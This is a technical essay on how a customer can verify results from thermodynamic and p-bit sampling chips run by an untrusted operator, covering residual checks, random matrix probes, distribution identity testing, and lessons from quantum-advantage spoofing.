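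For the 2×2 matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 off it, and b = (1, 0), the solution is (0.667, 0.333). With 10,000 readings and β = 1, the residual should have a length of about 0.02, and it will exceed 0.06 in fewer than one in a thousand honest runs. If the operator returns (0.70, 0.30), the residual is (0.1, −0.1), with a length of 0.14, and the verifier rejects the answer. The answer (0.70, 0.367) is just as far from the solution, but its residual is only 0.047 long, so it passes.

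The two errors point in different directions, and the matrix stretches one three times as much as the other. This ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is the matrix's condition number. The relative error in the solution can be as large as the condition number times the relative residual. Aifer and colleagues simulated systems of 5,000 equations with a condition number of 5,995, where even a relative residual of 0.001 would allow an error about six times as long as the solution. Their plots show the distance from the true solution, which a verifier can't measure without solving the system. A customer who needs more certainty can give the chip's answer to a digital solver as a starting point to shrink the residual further.

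Computing the residual takes one multiplication of a matrix by a vector, or about d² steps for d equations. The conjugate gradient method, a standard digital solver, needs about that much work in each iteration, and the number of iterations grows with the square root of the condition number. In simulations of the chip by Aifer and colleagues, the most time-consuming part was preparing the matrix digitally, which also takes about d² steps, so checking a solution takes about as much work as loading the problem. The check works equally well when solving the system is one step in a larger job. *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025), for example, proposes solving systems on such hardware to choose the steps of neural network training.

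### Inverses and random probes

The covariance of the oscillators gives the whole inverse of A. Checking a claimed inverse X by computing AX and comparing it with the identity matrix would take about d³ steps, as many as computing an inverse digitally. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that avoids computing the full product. To check whether AB = C, the verifier draws a random vector ω and compares A(Bω) with Cω. For an inverse, this means checking that A(Xω) equals ω. With 5,000 rows, one check takes 50 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion for the full product.

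In the original version, ω consists of random zeros and ones, and a wrong product passes k independent probes with a probability of at most 2⁻ᵏ. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, drew the entries of ω from a standard normal distribution instead. With exact arithmetic, a wrong product then passes with probability zero. With a tolerance of ε for each entry, it passes a single probe with a probability of at most 2Φ(ε/s) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the Euclidean length of the longest row of the error matrix. If s is ten times the tolerance, one probe misses the error at most 8% of the time, and three probes all miss it at most about 0.05% of the time.

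The operator must not know the probes in advance. Ji and colleagues show why with an older method that compares row and column sums, which is like using a fixed probe of all ones. In their example, the correct product has rows (5, 6) and (7, 6). A memory fault that swaps the two columns changes the rows to (6, 5) and (6, 7) but leaves every row and column sum the same. A random probe weights the columns differently, so it exposes the swap.

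Verifiers of ordinary AI computations already use both exact checks and checks with a tolerance. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the usual systems convert a model's numbers to integers so that the comparison can be exact. Its own system has to check results in floating point, so it uses Gaussian probes with a tolerance. A covariance estimated from noise always needs a tolerance, much larger than rounding requires. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026), a check of 16-bit products allowed a relative residual of 0.0006 and caught a corrupted result at 0.002, with at most a 0.4% chance of a miss.

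For an inverse computed from N independent samples, the mean squared residual over many probes is (tr A × tr A⁻¹ + d)/N, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For eight identical, uncoupled cells, the residual is typically 3/√N times as long as the probe. That is 2.7% for the 12,000 samples Melanson and colleagues took in their inversion experiments. Reducing it to 0.06% would take about 25 million samples. Couplings make the residual larger because they increase tr A × tr A⁻¹.

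On the prototype, the error of the inverse fell as samples accumulated but levelled off above zero, probably because the capacitors differed slightly from their nominal values. If every capacitor on an uncoupled board were 1% off, the sampling error would shrink to the size of this fault after about 90,000 samples, and an honest operator who kept sampling would eventually fail a test whose tolerance depended only on the sample count. The tolerance must therefore allow for component errors, which lets a dishonest operator hide errors of the same size. The noise source also has to be calibrated, because noise power that is 5% too high makes every entry of the inverse 5% too large. The solution of a linear system stays correct, because the mean doesn't depend on temperature.

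Random probes save less time in practice than the step counts suggest. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) timed Freivalds' test with ten probes on three kinds of hardware and found that its running time relative to the full product falls in proportion to 1/n for matrices of size n. But modern accelerators run large square products at close to full speed and long, thin ones much more slowly, so the test saves time only at larger sizes than the step counts imply. *Maverick* (2026) notes that the test saves nothing for the product of a matrix and a single vector, since applying the probe takes as long as computing the product. A random probe therefore doesn't speed up a one-off residual check. If many systems share the same matrix A, however, the verifier can multiply the probe by A once, keep the result secret and check each further residual in about d steps.

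Some definite answers have no quick check. Aifer and colleagues also propose estimating a matrix's determinant from the work needed to change the couplings, but a determinant has no residual to check. The operator could supply a factorisation of the matrix, which random probes can check and which readily gives the determinant. However, computing that factorisation digitally is the computation the chip was meant to avoid.

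A correct inverse doesn't prove that any noise was involved, either. Kirsten, Selby and colleagues proved in *Theoretical analysis of thermodynamic matrix inversion* that, to a first approximation, the covariance on such a chip evolves like a deterministic algorithm that reduces the residual step by step. Their digital version of the algorithm ran more than 100,000 times faster than a simulator of the noisy process. That comparison doesn't show whether it would beat a physical chip, but an operator could use it to produce inverses that pass the test.

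### Optimisation, where only half the claim is checkable

The goal of an optimisation job is to find a configuration with the lowest energy or close to it. The couplings and biases encode the problem, such as the cost of a delivery route, and the chip moves randomly through configurations, tending towards low energies. The verifier can compute the energy of the returned configuration exactly. On a fully used Z1, this means adding up about 2.4 million terms, which takes an ordinary computer milliseconds. If the contract requires an energy below a stated target, this check is enough.

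A claim that a configuration has the lowest possible energy is harder to check. In a few cases, a simple bound is enough. No configuration can have an energy below minus the sum of the absolute values of all the couplings and biases. In the two-p-bit model, this bound is −1.5, which is the energy of (+1, +1), so that configuration must be optimal. But the bound can't always be reached. When three p-bits are each coupled to the other two with strength −1, every pair lowers the energy by disagreeing, but only two of the three pairs can disagree at once. The lowest energy is therefore −1, while the bound is −3. For large problems with many such conflicts, nobody knows a general way to prove optimality without an enormous search.

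*Probabilistic Computers for MIMO Detection* (2026) gives the example of a radio receiver with many antennas, which has to work out which combination of +1s and −1s a group of transmitters sent. The most plausible combination is the one with the lowest energy. A verifier can try all 65,536 combinations of 16 transmitted values, but not the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of 64. The study's hardware designs use two p-bits for each variable to reduce the number of connections per p-bit. Because those two p-bits can disagree, a verifier should compute the energy in the original problem, where each variable has only one value.

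When the verifier can't find the best energy, it can build test problems with a known solution and count how often the operator finds it. Suppose one honest run finds the optimum 20% of the time and the operator has promised the best of 20 runs. An operator who does all 20 should find the optimum in 98.8% of jobs, but one who does only five will still find it in 67%, so a single good answer is weak evidence that all 20 runs were done. Over 30 test problems, the honest operator has a 71% chance of never failing, while the operator who does five runs should fail about ten times.

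A solution to a convex problem can come with a proof that it is optimal. In a convex quadratic program, the function to be minimized is bowl-shaped and the constraints are linear. *Thermodynamic Algorithms for Quadratic Programming* (2024) solves these programs by alternating between a Gaussian chip, which handles the linear systems, and a GPU, which does the rest. The solution has a set of multipliers, one for each constraint, that together give a lower bound on the function's value. If the bound equals the value at the returned solution, no better solution exists. The verifier can ignore the chip's intermediate answers, because an error that made the solution worse would leave a gap between the bound and that value.

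### When the sample is the product

Normal Computing designed CN101 both for linear systems and for random sampling in simulations and statistical inference. The residual check covers only the linear systems. Any sample a customer receives is a possible configuration under the model, so its energy can't show whether the chip sampled correctly. In the two-p-bit model, the configuration (−1, +1) has the highest energy of the four, but a chip that samples correctly still returns it 3.2% of the time. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the market simulator that Amico and colleagues compiled for Z1, which produces possible future price movements. A single simulated month of trading can't be wrong in the way that a solution to an equation can.

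Z1T also ends with a step of this kind. After the digital readout scores every possible next token, Z1 draws one at random. A verifier can recompute the scores and find, for example, that the reported token had a probability of 2%. A chip working correctly would draw that token once in fifty tries on average, but an operator who wanted that particular word could also report it without drawing it.

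## Testing a whole distribution from samples alone

A single random sample can rarely prove a sampling chip wrong, so a verifier has to collect many samples and judge them together. In identity testing, as *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) defines it, the verifier has a complete description of a target distribution q and receives independent samples from an unknown distribution p. The test must accept when p equals q and reject when the total variation distance between them is at least ε, each with probability at least 1 − δ. For distances between 0 and ε, either answer counts as correct. The samples are the verifier's only evidence about p, since in this setting it cannot clamp p-bits or demand a proof from the operator.

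### Counting repeated samples

A chip with n uncoupled, unbiased p-bits should return each of its N = 2ⁿ configurations equally often. A verifier can test this by counting collisions, meaning pairs of identical samples. Two draws from the uniform distribution agree with probability 1/N, and any other distribution over the same configurations gives a higher probability. At a total variation distance of ε from uniform, it is at least (1 + 4ε²)/N. Since m samples contain about m²/2 pairs, a correct chip should produce about m²/(2N) collisions, with random variation of about the square root of that number. The extra collisions from a faulty chip exceed this variation once m reaches roughly √N/ε². Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, proved that counting collisions needs as few samples as any test can, up to a constant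 factor.

Twenty p-bits have 1,048,576 configurations. With ε = 0.1, √N/ε² comes to 102,400 samples, in which an honest chip should produce 5,000 collisions on average, with a standard deviation of about 71. A faulty chip that makes half of the configurations 20% more likely than they should be and the other half 20% less likely is at a distance of 0.1 and will produce about 5,200 collisions. A verifier who rejects above 5,100 will misjudge either chip about 8% of the time, and doubling the number of samples brings the error below 0.3%.

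The definition does not specify what the test should do with a chip that is slightly wrong, as every real chip is. Suppose an otherwise perfect 20-p-bit chip gets stuck once in a thousand draws, always returning the same configuration. Its distance from uniform is only 0.001, but in 100,000 draws the roughly 100 identical samples add about 5,000 collisions, and the test rejects the chip. *Sample complexity of device-independently certified "quantum supremacy"* (Hangleiter, Kliesch and colleagues, 2018) points out that a test that must also accept small deviations is harder to build.

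Targets that aren't uniform need one extra step. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a result by Oded Goldreich that turns any fully specified target into a uniform one with constant-factor overhead. In the two-p-bit model from the first section, for example, the four configurations have probabilities 0.644, 0.087, 0.032 and 0.237. The verifier assigns 644, 87, 32 and 237 distinct labels to them, respectively. It then replaces each sample from the chip with one of that configuration's labels, chosen at random. If the chip is correct, all 1,000 labels are equally likely, and the verifier can count collisions among them. But assigning the labels requires the actual probabilities, and therefore the partition function.

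A verifier who can't compute the probabilities may still have a trusted sampler, such as a GPU running the same Gibbs updates for long enough. The verifier must then compare two unknown distributions, which takes more samples. According to *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023), the best possible test needs on the order of N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √N/ε² samples, whichever is larger. The table leaves out constant factors and sets ε to 0.1. The times assume 50 million independent samples per second, which is the highest sweep rate Extropic gives for Z1, with every sweep counted as an independent sample.

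| p-bits | Samples if the target probabilities are known | Time | Samples if the verifier only has a trusted sampler | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁵ | 2 milliseconds | 2.2 × 10⁵ | 4 milliseconds |
| 40 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 2 seconds | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 46 seconds |
| 60 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 36 minutes | 2.4 × 10¹³ | 5 days |
| 80 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 25 days | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 155 years |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 71 years | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.6 million years |

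At a million sweeps per second, the low end of Extropic's range, the test would take about 3,600 years instead of 71. The verifier would also have to store 1.4 exabytes of samples to look for repeats.

More computing power doesn't help, because the samples don't contain enough information. Hangleiter and colleagues gave a hypothetical verifier unlimited computing power and the exact probability of every outcome. For a fixed ε, it still needed at least about 1/√p samples, where p is the probability of the most likely outcome. Flat distributions, in which no outcome is likely, therefore require the most samples.

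A distribution that favours some configurations takes fewer samples to test. Hangleiter and colleagues use a formula by Gregory and Paul Valiant that replaces √N with a measure of how spread out the target distribution is. For 100 independent p-bits that each come out +1 with probability 0.9, the formula gives at most about 10¹¹ samples, which take about half an hour to draw at 50 million per second. Biases and couplings can therefore make a test practical, provided the verifier knows the probabilities.

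### When only the biases and couplings can be wrong

These lower bounds allow the faulty chip to follow any distribution at all. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Kamath (2016), in *Testing Ising Models*, asked how much easier the problem becomes if the chip certainly samples from some Ising model, so that only its biases and couplings can be wrong. For two Ising models, the KL divergences in the two directions add up to

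Σ (h′ᵢ − hᵢ)(m′ᵢ − mᵢ) + Σ (J′ᵢⱼ − Jᵢⱼ)(c′ᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ)

Here m is the mean of a p-bit, c is the mean of the product of two coupled p-bits (their pair correlation), and the primes mark the chip's values. The partition function cancels. For the chip in the first section that ignores the first bias, h is off by 0.5 and the mean of the first p-bit is off by 0.462. The product of these errors is 0.231, which matches the sum of the two divergences given there, 0.111 and 0.120.

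If the sum is large, at least one of its terms must be large. A chip far from the target therefore has at least one mean or pair correlation that is noticeably off, so the verifier only needs to measure the means and pair correlations and compare them with the correct values. For example, a chip with 100 p-bits and 16 neighbours per p-bit has at most 800 connections. A total variation distance of 0.1 implies that the two divergences add up to at least 0.04. If no bias or coupling exceeds 1, some pair correlation must then be off by at least 0.0000125, or some mean by at least 0.0001. A standard bound on the error of averages shows that 4.4 × 10¹¹ samples are enough to measure all 900 quantities that accurately, with at most a one-in-three chance of a wrong verdict. Collecting them takes two and a half hours at 50 million samples per second, compared with 71 years for the general test.

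The number of samples grows with the square of the number of connections, so it can be enormous even though it is polynomial. For all 269,568 p-bits of Z1, the same calculation gives 6 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take about two million years to read out at the assumed speed of Z1's data link. This sample count is a worst-case guarantee, for an error spread thinly over millions of couplings. A single p-bit with a badly wrong bias would show up after a few thousand samples.

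The test also assumes that the verifier already knows the correct means and pair correlations. Daskalakis and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, because nobody knows an efficient way to compute these values from the biases and couplings in general. For ferromagnetic models, in which all couplings are positive, fast algorithms can estimate these values if all the biases have the same sign. *Lower bounds for testing graphical models* (Bezáková, Blanca and colleagues, 2019) gives an improved test for ferromagnetic models, and the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on how strong the couplings are.

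When couplings of either sign are weak, a verifier can also find the correct averages by simulating the model on an ordinary computer, because Gibbs updates mix quickly. One standard condition for this is that the sum of tanh|J| over each p-bit's neighbours stays below 1. If a p-bit has 16 equally strong connections, |J| must be below about 0.063.

### Why strong couplings make testing hard

Bezáková and colleagues proved that no such shortcut exists for some models with strong negative couplings unless RP = NP. That would mean randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Neighbouring variables in these models tend to take opposite values, so finding a lowest-energy configuration means dividing a network into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. This is the maximum-cut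 problem, for which no fast algorithm is known. Let d be the largest number of neighbours of any variable and β the largest coupling strength (in the paper's convention, twice |J|). If βd grows faster than log n, a polynomial-time identity test would yield a fast randomised algorithm for maximum cut, which would imply RP = NP.

In *Hardness of Identity Testing for Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Potts models*, Blanca, Chen and colleagues (2020) extended the result to restricted Boltzmann machines, which are Ising models whose variables form two groups, with connections only between the groups. Again, no polynomial-time test exists when βd grows faster than log n, unless RP = NP. This holds even if the test only has to reject distributions that barely overlap with the target. When βd is at most a constant multiple of log n, an efficient test exists. It uses a learning algorithm by Adam Klivans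 and Raghu Meka to infer the couplings from the samples, then compares them with the declared ones. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with βd.

Every Ising model on Z1 is a restricted Boltzmann machine in this sense, because each connection links a black p-bit to a white one. But the theorem is about the hardest members of the class, and it doesn't show that any of them fit Z1's short-range wiring. It also assumes that the verifier sees every variable. Extropic's host computer discards the hidden ones, and Blanca and colleagues note that testing without them is hard in general, again unless RP = NP.

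Strong couplings make a distribution harder to test because they split the likely configurations into separate clusters. If 1,000 p-bits are coupled so strongly that nearly all of them agree, most samples will be almost entirely +1 or almost entirely −1. A verifier can easily check whether samples look right within each cluster, but also needs to know how often each cluster should occur. With no biases, symmetry makes the two clusters equally likely. In a less regular model, each cluster's share depends on the sum of exp(−energy) over its configurations, which is itself a partition function.

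Blanca and colleagues make this connection exact with a proof, which they present in full for the Potts model, a relative of the Ising model with three or more values per variable. To find the partition function of a difficult network, they attach that network to a much larger one in which every variable is connected to every other. They tune the large network so that either of two kinds of configuration can dominate. In one kind, the large network forces all variables of the difficult network to take the same value. In the other, it leaves them nearly free, and the total weight of these configurations is proportional to the unknown partition function. Which kind dominates depends on whether that partition function is above or below a guess used to set the tuning. The samples for the test come from a second model, which is easy to simulate and nearly always in the forced state. An identity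 test that compares these samples with the combined model therefore shows whether the guess was too high or too low, and repeating the test with new guesses narrows the range that contains the answer.

An operator's chip would also have difficulty sampling these models. A verifier who can sample a model efficiently can also test it efficiently, by generating reference samples and computing the averages from them. If Gibbs updates mix quickly on a model, the verifier can run them on a GPU, though this uses more energy. The hardness results apply to models with no fast sampler. They matter when an operator claims to have equilibrium samples from such a model, because a verifier who suspects that the chip never reached equilibrium may have no practical way to prove it.

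### Partial tests, and distributions that pass them

The efficient tests all assume that the chip samples from some Ising model, but a fault can easily break this assumption. It fails if a coupling has different values in its two directions. If the biases change during a run, the samples come from a mixture of Ising models, which is usually not an Ising model itself. If hidden variables are discarded, the distribution of the remaining variables is usually not an Ising model either. A dishonest operator has no reason to sample from an Ising model at all. Without the assumption, each of the usual tests covers only some of the ways a distribution can be wrong.

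**Means and pair correlations.** Checking these is the test by Daskalakis and colleagues without its guarantee. The average magnetisation that Aadit and colleagues used is a coarser version. If a job requires 127 independent, unbiased p-bits, an operator can fool this test by drawing only seven random values of ±1 for each sample. Each of the 127 non-empty subsets of those values gives one p-bit, which is the product of the values in the subset. Every p-bit then has a mean of 0, and so does the product of any two, so all 127 means and 8,001 pair correlations are exactly right. But the operator can return only 128 of the 2¹²⁷ possible configurations, so the total variation distance from the correct distribution is almost 1. Collision counting detects this quickly, because the first repeat typically appears after about 14 samples.

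The same kind of error can occur in a coupled model. With three p-bits, a fault could add the same small amount of probability to each of the four configurations whose product is +1 and subtract that amount from each of the other four. Every mean and pair correlation would stay the same, whatever the couplings.

The verifier can compute the energy of each sample and compare the histogram of energies with the expected one. One version of this test needs neither the partition function nor a reference sampler. The chip runs the job twice, the second time with all biases and couplings 10% larger. The verifier uses the original biases and couplings to compute energies for both runs, so the number of configurations at each energy is the same and cancels when the verifier divides the first histogram by the second. The logarithm of the ratio should be a straight line that rises by 0.1 per unit of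 energy. A chip with the wrong noise level will usually give a different slope.

In a model without biases, flipping every p-bit leaves the energy unchanged. A chip that always returns whichever of the two mirror images has its first p-bit at +1 will therefore produce a perfect energy histogram at every setting, although its total variation distance from the target is 0.5. The mean of the first p-bit would reveal the error. A dishonest operator can match the histogram with far fewer configurations. If 100 p-bits have no biases and 800 connections, each of strength +1 or −1, there are at most 801 possible energies. The operator can store one configuration for each energy that occurs and return it as often as that energy should appear. Grouping outcomes, here by energy, is called coarse-graining. Hangleiter and colleagues say it helps to rule out plausible alternatives, such as the uniform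 distribution, but fails against an adversary.

A verifier with a trusted sampler can compare its samples with the chip's by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two configurations are. For example, the kernel could be 1 for identical configurations and be multiplied by 0.9 for each p-bit that differs. The verifier adds the average similarity among the chip's samples to the average among the trusted samples, then subtracts twice the average between the two groups. For this kernel, the result converges to zero only if the two distributions are equal. Enough samples would therefore expose any wrong distribution, but for some, collecting them would take longer than anyone could wait.

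Suppose a job asks for 100 independent, unbiased p-bits. The operator draws 99 of them properly and sets the last to the product of the others. Half of all configurations can then never occur, so the distance is 0.5, but any 99 of the p-bits are still independent and unbiased. The kernel test's expected result is 0.05¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹³⁰, and distinguishing that from sampling noise would take around 10¹²⁸ samples. A stricter kernel that gives 0 to any two different configurations, and so only counts collisions, would reduce this to about 3 × 10¹⁵. A verifier who happened to check the product of all 100 p-bits would notice the fault within a dozen samples, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of p-bits whose product could be checked.

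A fault like this could arise by accident. Linear-feedback shift registers, a kind of pseudo-random generator that needs little hardware, compute each new bit from a fixed combination of earlier ones, so their outputs obey relations of exactly this form. An operator who replaced thermal noise with such a generator could introduce some of these relations into the samples.

Kernel tests also work only if the trusted sampler is correct. If a chip and a GPU start from the same configuration and both stop too early, their samples will agree even though neither set is close to the equilibrium distribution.

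### The precedent of quantum sampling

Physicists have faced the same problem since 2019, when Google announced that a quantum computer had completed a task no classical computer could do in reasonable time. In this task, called random circuit sampling, the machine applies a random sequence of operations (the circuit) to n quantum bits, or qubits, and then measures them. The result is a random string of n zeros and ones, and the circuit determines the probability of each string.

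The year before, Hangleiter and colleagues had proved that a verifier can't efficiently check such a machine from its samples alone. The random circuit spreads probability thinly over exponentially many strings. Theorists use this flatness to argue that the distribution is hard to imitate, but it also means that a verifier needs exponentially many samples. The problem doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, or even on the distribution being hard to sample. Hangleiter and colleagues point out that the uniform distribution, which anyone can sample with coin flips, is just as impossible to certify efficiently from samples. A sampling chip with many weakly coupled p-bits has the same problem.

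Experimenters therefore replaced the distance between distributions with a score, the linear cross-entropy benchmark:

score = 2ⁿ × (average ideal probability of the returned strings) − 1

Uniformly random strings have an average ideal probability of 2⁻ⁿ and score 0. For a sufficiently random circuit, a perfect device returns likely strings often enough to double that average, which gives a score of 1. Relatively few samples are enough to estimate the score, but computing the ideal probabilities takes exponential time. *A game of quantum advantage* (2020) noted that nobody knew of an efficient test even for telling a random circuit's output from uniform noise.

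For the largest circuits, experimenters had to estimate the score indirectly. They extrapolated from smaller or simpler circuits, or computed related quantities that were easier to obtain (Hangleiter 2026, *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*). One team ran its circuits backwards and measured how often the qubits returned to their starting state. A thermal chip can't be run backwards this way, because a Gibbs update erases the old value of the variable it redraws. Hangleiter considers the estimates sound because different methods agreed and a later exact calculation confirmed the 2019 score.

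Classical computers eventually matched the first experiment. Google's 53-qubit machine took 200 seconds for a job that was estimated to need 10,000 years on a classical computer. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, trace how that estimate fell to two and a half days on a supercomputer, and how GPUs then did the job in days, hours and finally minutes. The machine's low score made imitation easier, because a classical program that only has to match a low score can simplify the circuit. Scores on the superconducting machines were between 0.05% and 0.2%. Hangleiter knows of no simulation of the larger experiments that followed, which have reached 98 qubits.

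Others found classical algorithms that score well without simulating the circuit accurately. Aaronson and Gunn (2019), in *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, had argued that this should be hard, assuming that no fast classical algorithm can estimate the probability of a given string even slightly better than by always guessing 2⁻ⁿ. Later work showed that such assumptions fail for shallow circuits. Programs called spoofers exploit this by inserting strong noise at chosen places, which cuts the circuit into pieces that are easy to simulate. The resulting state has almost nothing in common with the correct one, but the score stays high. According to Hangleiter, spoofers' scores are of the same order of magnitude as those of the experiments. They still fall faster than the machines' scores as circuits get deeper, and whether better spoofers could close that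 gap is an open question. Oh, Jiang and Fefferman (2022), in *Spoofing cross entropy measure in boson sampling*, proposed a classical spoofing algorithm for boson sampling, a related task for machines that use light.

### Built-in checks in 2026

The latest experiments are designed to avoid the score. Qiu and colleagues describe a design by Martiel and colleagues whose circuits consist mainly of Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently. The experimenters use extra qubits to detect errors and keep only the runs in which they detect none. This lets them measure the fidelity, the overlap between the state they prepared and the ideal one, without simulating the hard part. They make the task hard by measuring the output in a different basis or by adding T gates, which are not Clifford gates. In July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit circuit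 of this type, with 468 T gates, met the criteria for quantum advantage.

Researchers using classical computers soon computed the exact probabilities of that machine's samples. The experimenters then posted a harder circuit with 64 qubits and 314 T gates. By November, Qiu and colleagues had used eight GPUs to sample both this circuit and an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates.

| | 70 qubits, hardware | 70 qubits, GPUs | 64 qubits, hardware | 64 qubits, GPUs |
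|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.37 | exact, up to rounding | at least 0.349 | at least 0.908 |
| Cross-entropy score | 0.466 | 1.025 | 0.390 | 1.009 |
| Run time (seconds) | 1,950 | 1,265 | 870 | 864 |

They traced the weakness of the 64-qubit circuit to its error-detection checks. A T gate can only go where it doesn't disturb these checks, and most such places are near the end of the circuit, where T gates make the circuit only slightly harder to simulate. Of the 314 T gates, 278 were in the last ten of 73 layers. The experimenters responded within a week with a version that has 35 T gates in its first half. That version is too hard for this classical method to simulate, but has a certified fidelity of only 0.162.

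The classical fidelity of 0.908 came from an audit of the process. Before the run, Qiu and colleagues picked 64 of the 1,389 samples to recompute at higher precision. Even if all 64 had been perfect, the audit couldn't have certified more than 0.911. That fidelity of 0.908 limits the total variation distance to about 0.30. Nobody could have obtained this guarantee from 1,389 strings of 64 bits alone. The audit was possible because Qiu and colleagues knew exactly how their sampler worked and had recorded its random choices.

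The quantum checks likewise depend on trusting whoever ran the machine. Hangleiter notes that anyone can easily make up samples that pass them. To let remote customers check an operator they don't trust, researchers have tried hiding a secret in the circuit, such as a string that comes up unusually often and that only the verifier knows. Two well-known schemes of this kind failed because others worked out the secret from the circuit description. Researchers still don't know whether such a scheme can work on machines available in the near future.

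### Energies without a partition function

An Ising model's equivalent of a cross-entropy score is much easier to compute. The negative logarithm of a configuration's probability is its energy plus ln Z, so the average over many samples is their mean energy plus a constant. A verifier can calculate that mean energy for a full-size Z1 job without extrapolation. Telling an Ising model's output from uniform noise is also easy if the couplings or biases are substantial. In the two-p-bit model, correct samples have a mean energy of −0.99, and uniform samples have a mean energy of 0.

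The mean energy is as easy to game as the quantum score. Suppose an operator returns (+1, +1) 83% of the time and (−1, +1) the other 17%, and never returns the other two configurations. The mean energy is again −0.99, but the total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.32. What gives this distribution away is its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the samples are. It is 0.45 instead of 0.95. In general, the KL divergence from the chip's distribution to the Boltzmann distribution equals

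(chip's mean energy − correct mean energy) − (chip's entropy − correct entropy)

If the chip's entropy is at least as high as it should be and its mean energy is at most 0.02 too high, the divergence is at most 0.02 and the total variation distance at most 0.1. Hangleiter and colleagues mention a similar guarantee for quantum devices, which also relies on an assumption about entropy. An honest laboratory can support that assumption by measuring the noise. A verifier who distrusts the operator would have to establish the entropy from the samples, which again takes an impractical number of them if the distribution is large and nearly flat.

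The verifier also needs the correct mean energy and entropy, and the entropy is the mean energy plus ln Z. A standard method estimates ln Z in steps, starting with all biases and couplings at zero, where Z is exactly 2ⁿ. The verifier then scales them up to full strength, and each small step raises ln Z by the step size times the negative of the mean energy at that point. In the two-p-bit model, ln Z rises from 1.386 to 1.940. But if the operator's chip supplies those mean energies, a chip that samples wrongly will also produce a wrong Z. The verifier therefore needs an independent sampler for every step, and with strong couplings that sampler may not mix either.

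## Checking each random update against its known probability

Unlike the probability of a whole configuration, the probability of a single Gibbs update doesn't depend on the partition function. Given its neighbours' values s, a p-bit with bias h and couplings J should become +1 with probability sigmoid(2h + 2 Σ J s), so its average should be tanh(h + Σ J s). On Z1, the sum has at most 16 terms, so a verifier that knows the biases, couplings and neighbours' values can check any update. It can set the neighbours' values by clamping, or read them out of the running chip.

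### Clamping all p-bits but one

In the previous section's example, an operator was supposed to supply 100 independent, unbiased p-bits but set the last one to the product of the others. Detecting this by counting repeated samples would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ samples. A verifier who can clamp p-bits needs about ten draws. With 99 p-bits clamped, the free one should come out +1 half the time, but under the operator's rule it takes the same value on every draw. A correctly working chip would produce ten identical draws with probability 1/512.

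*Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen et al., 2022) works out how much this kind of access helps in general. Its verifier can request complete samples from the unknown distribution. It can also query a Coordinate Oracle by choosing one variable and fixing the values of all the others, and the oracle returns a random draw of that variable from its conditional distribution. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (Gay, He et al., 2025) suggests answering such a query physically, by putting the system in the chosen configuration and letting it make one Gibbs update.

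These queries only reveal local errors, so the verifier needs a guarantee that a large overall error can't hide behind tiny local ones. The condition that provides it is called approximate tensorization of entropy. A target distribution satisfies it with constant C if, for every distribution the chip might have,

KL(chip, target) ≤ C × Σᵢ (average KL for variable i, given all the others)

The left side is the KL divergence from the chip's distribution to the target. Each term on the right compares the chip's probabilities for one variable with the correct ones, averaged over the configurations the chip produces. If the target's variables are independent, C is 1.

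In the two-p-bit model, the faulty chip that ignores the first bias has an overall KL divergence of 0.120 to the target. The first p-bit contributes 0.054 to the local sum and the second contributes nothing, so C must be at least 0.120/0.054, or about 2.2. If the coupling is 3 instead of 1, the overall divergence is still 0.120, but the local sum falls to 0.0013 and C must be at least 90. The first p-bit now copies its neighbour almost every time, with or without its bias, so the missing bias has little effect on any single update.

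The verifier takes a sample from the chip, picks a p-bit at random, clamps the others at their sampled values and has the chip redraw the free one repeatedly. It then compares the frequency of +1 with the probability given by the formula. Since an error may be spread thinly over all updates or concentrated in a few, the verifier starts with a few p-bits and many draws of each, then doubles the number of p-bits and halves the draws of each in every later round. Gay and colleagues note that it can choose all the queries at random in advance.

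The test needs about n/ε queries, multiplied by C and some logarithmic factors, to detect a KL divergence of ε across n two-valued variables. Any fault with a total variation distance of 0.1 or more has a KL divergence of at least 0.02, so for 100 p-bits n/ε is 5,000. The logarithmic factors can raise this to a few million, still far below the roughly 10¹⁷ samples the general test needs for 100 unbiased p-bits. Unlike the test by Daskalakis and colleagues, this one doesn't assume that a faulty chip still samples from some Ising model.

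Blanca and colleagues also proved that no test with these queries can do much better. Suppose the target is uniform, and a faulty chip pairs off its p-bits at random and gives each pair a correlation of about ε/√n, where ε is now the total variation distance. The probability in any single query then differs from one half by about ε/√n. Detecting this difference takes about n/ε² draws, which is as many as the test uses, apart from logarithmic factors.

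### Where clamping stops helping

The test is efficient only if C stays moderate, which generally requires weak couplings. For models with at most d neighbours per variable, it is sufficient that (d − 1) tanh|J| stays below 1 by a fixed margin. With Z1's 16 neighbours, this condition requires |J| below about 0.067.

For models in which all couplings have the same negative value, the test runs in polynomial time below this limit. Blanca and colleagues showed that above it, no polynomial-time test exists for these models unless RP = NP, provided d is a sufficiently large constant. The hardness result in the previous section applied only when couplings grew stronger with the size of the model, but it assumed that the faulty chip follows an Ising model. Here the chip may follow any distribution, so it can be wrong in more ways, and testing becomes hard at weaker couplings.

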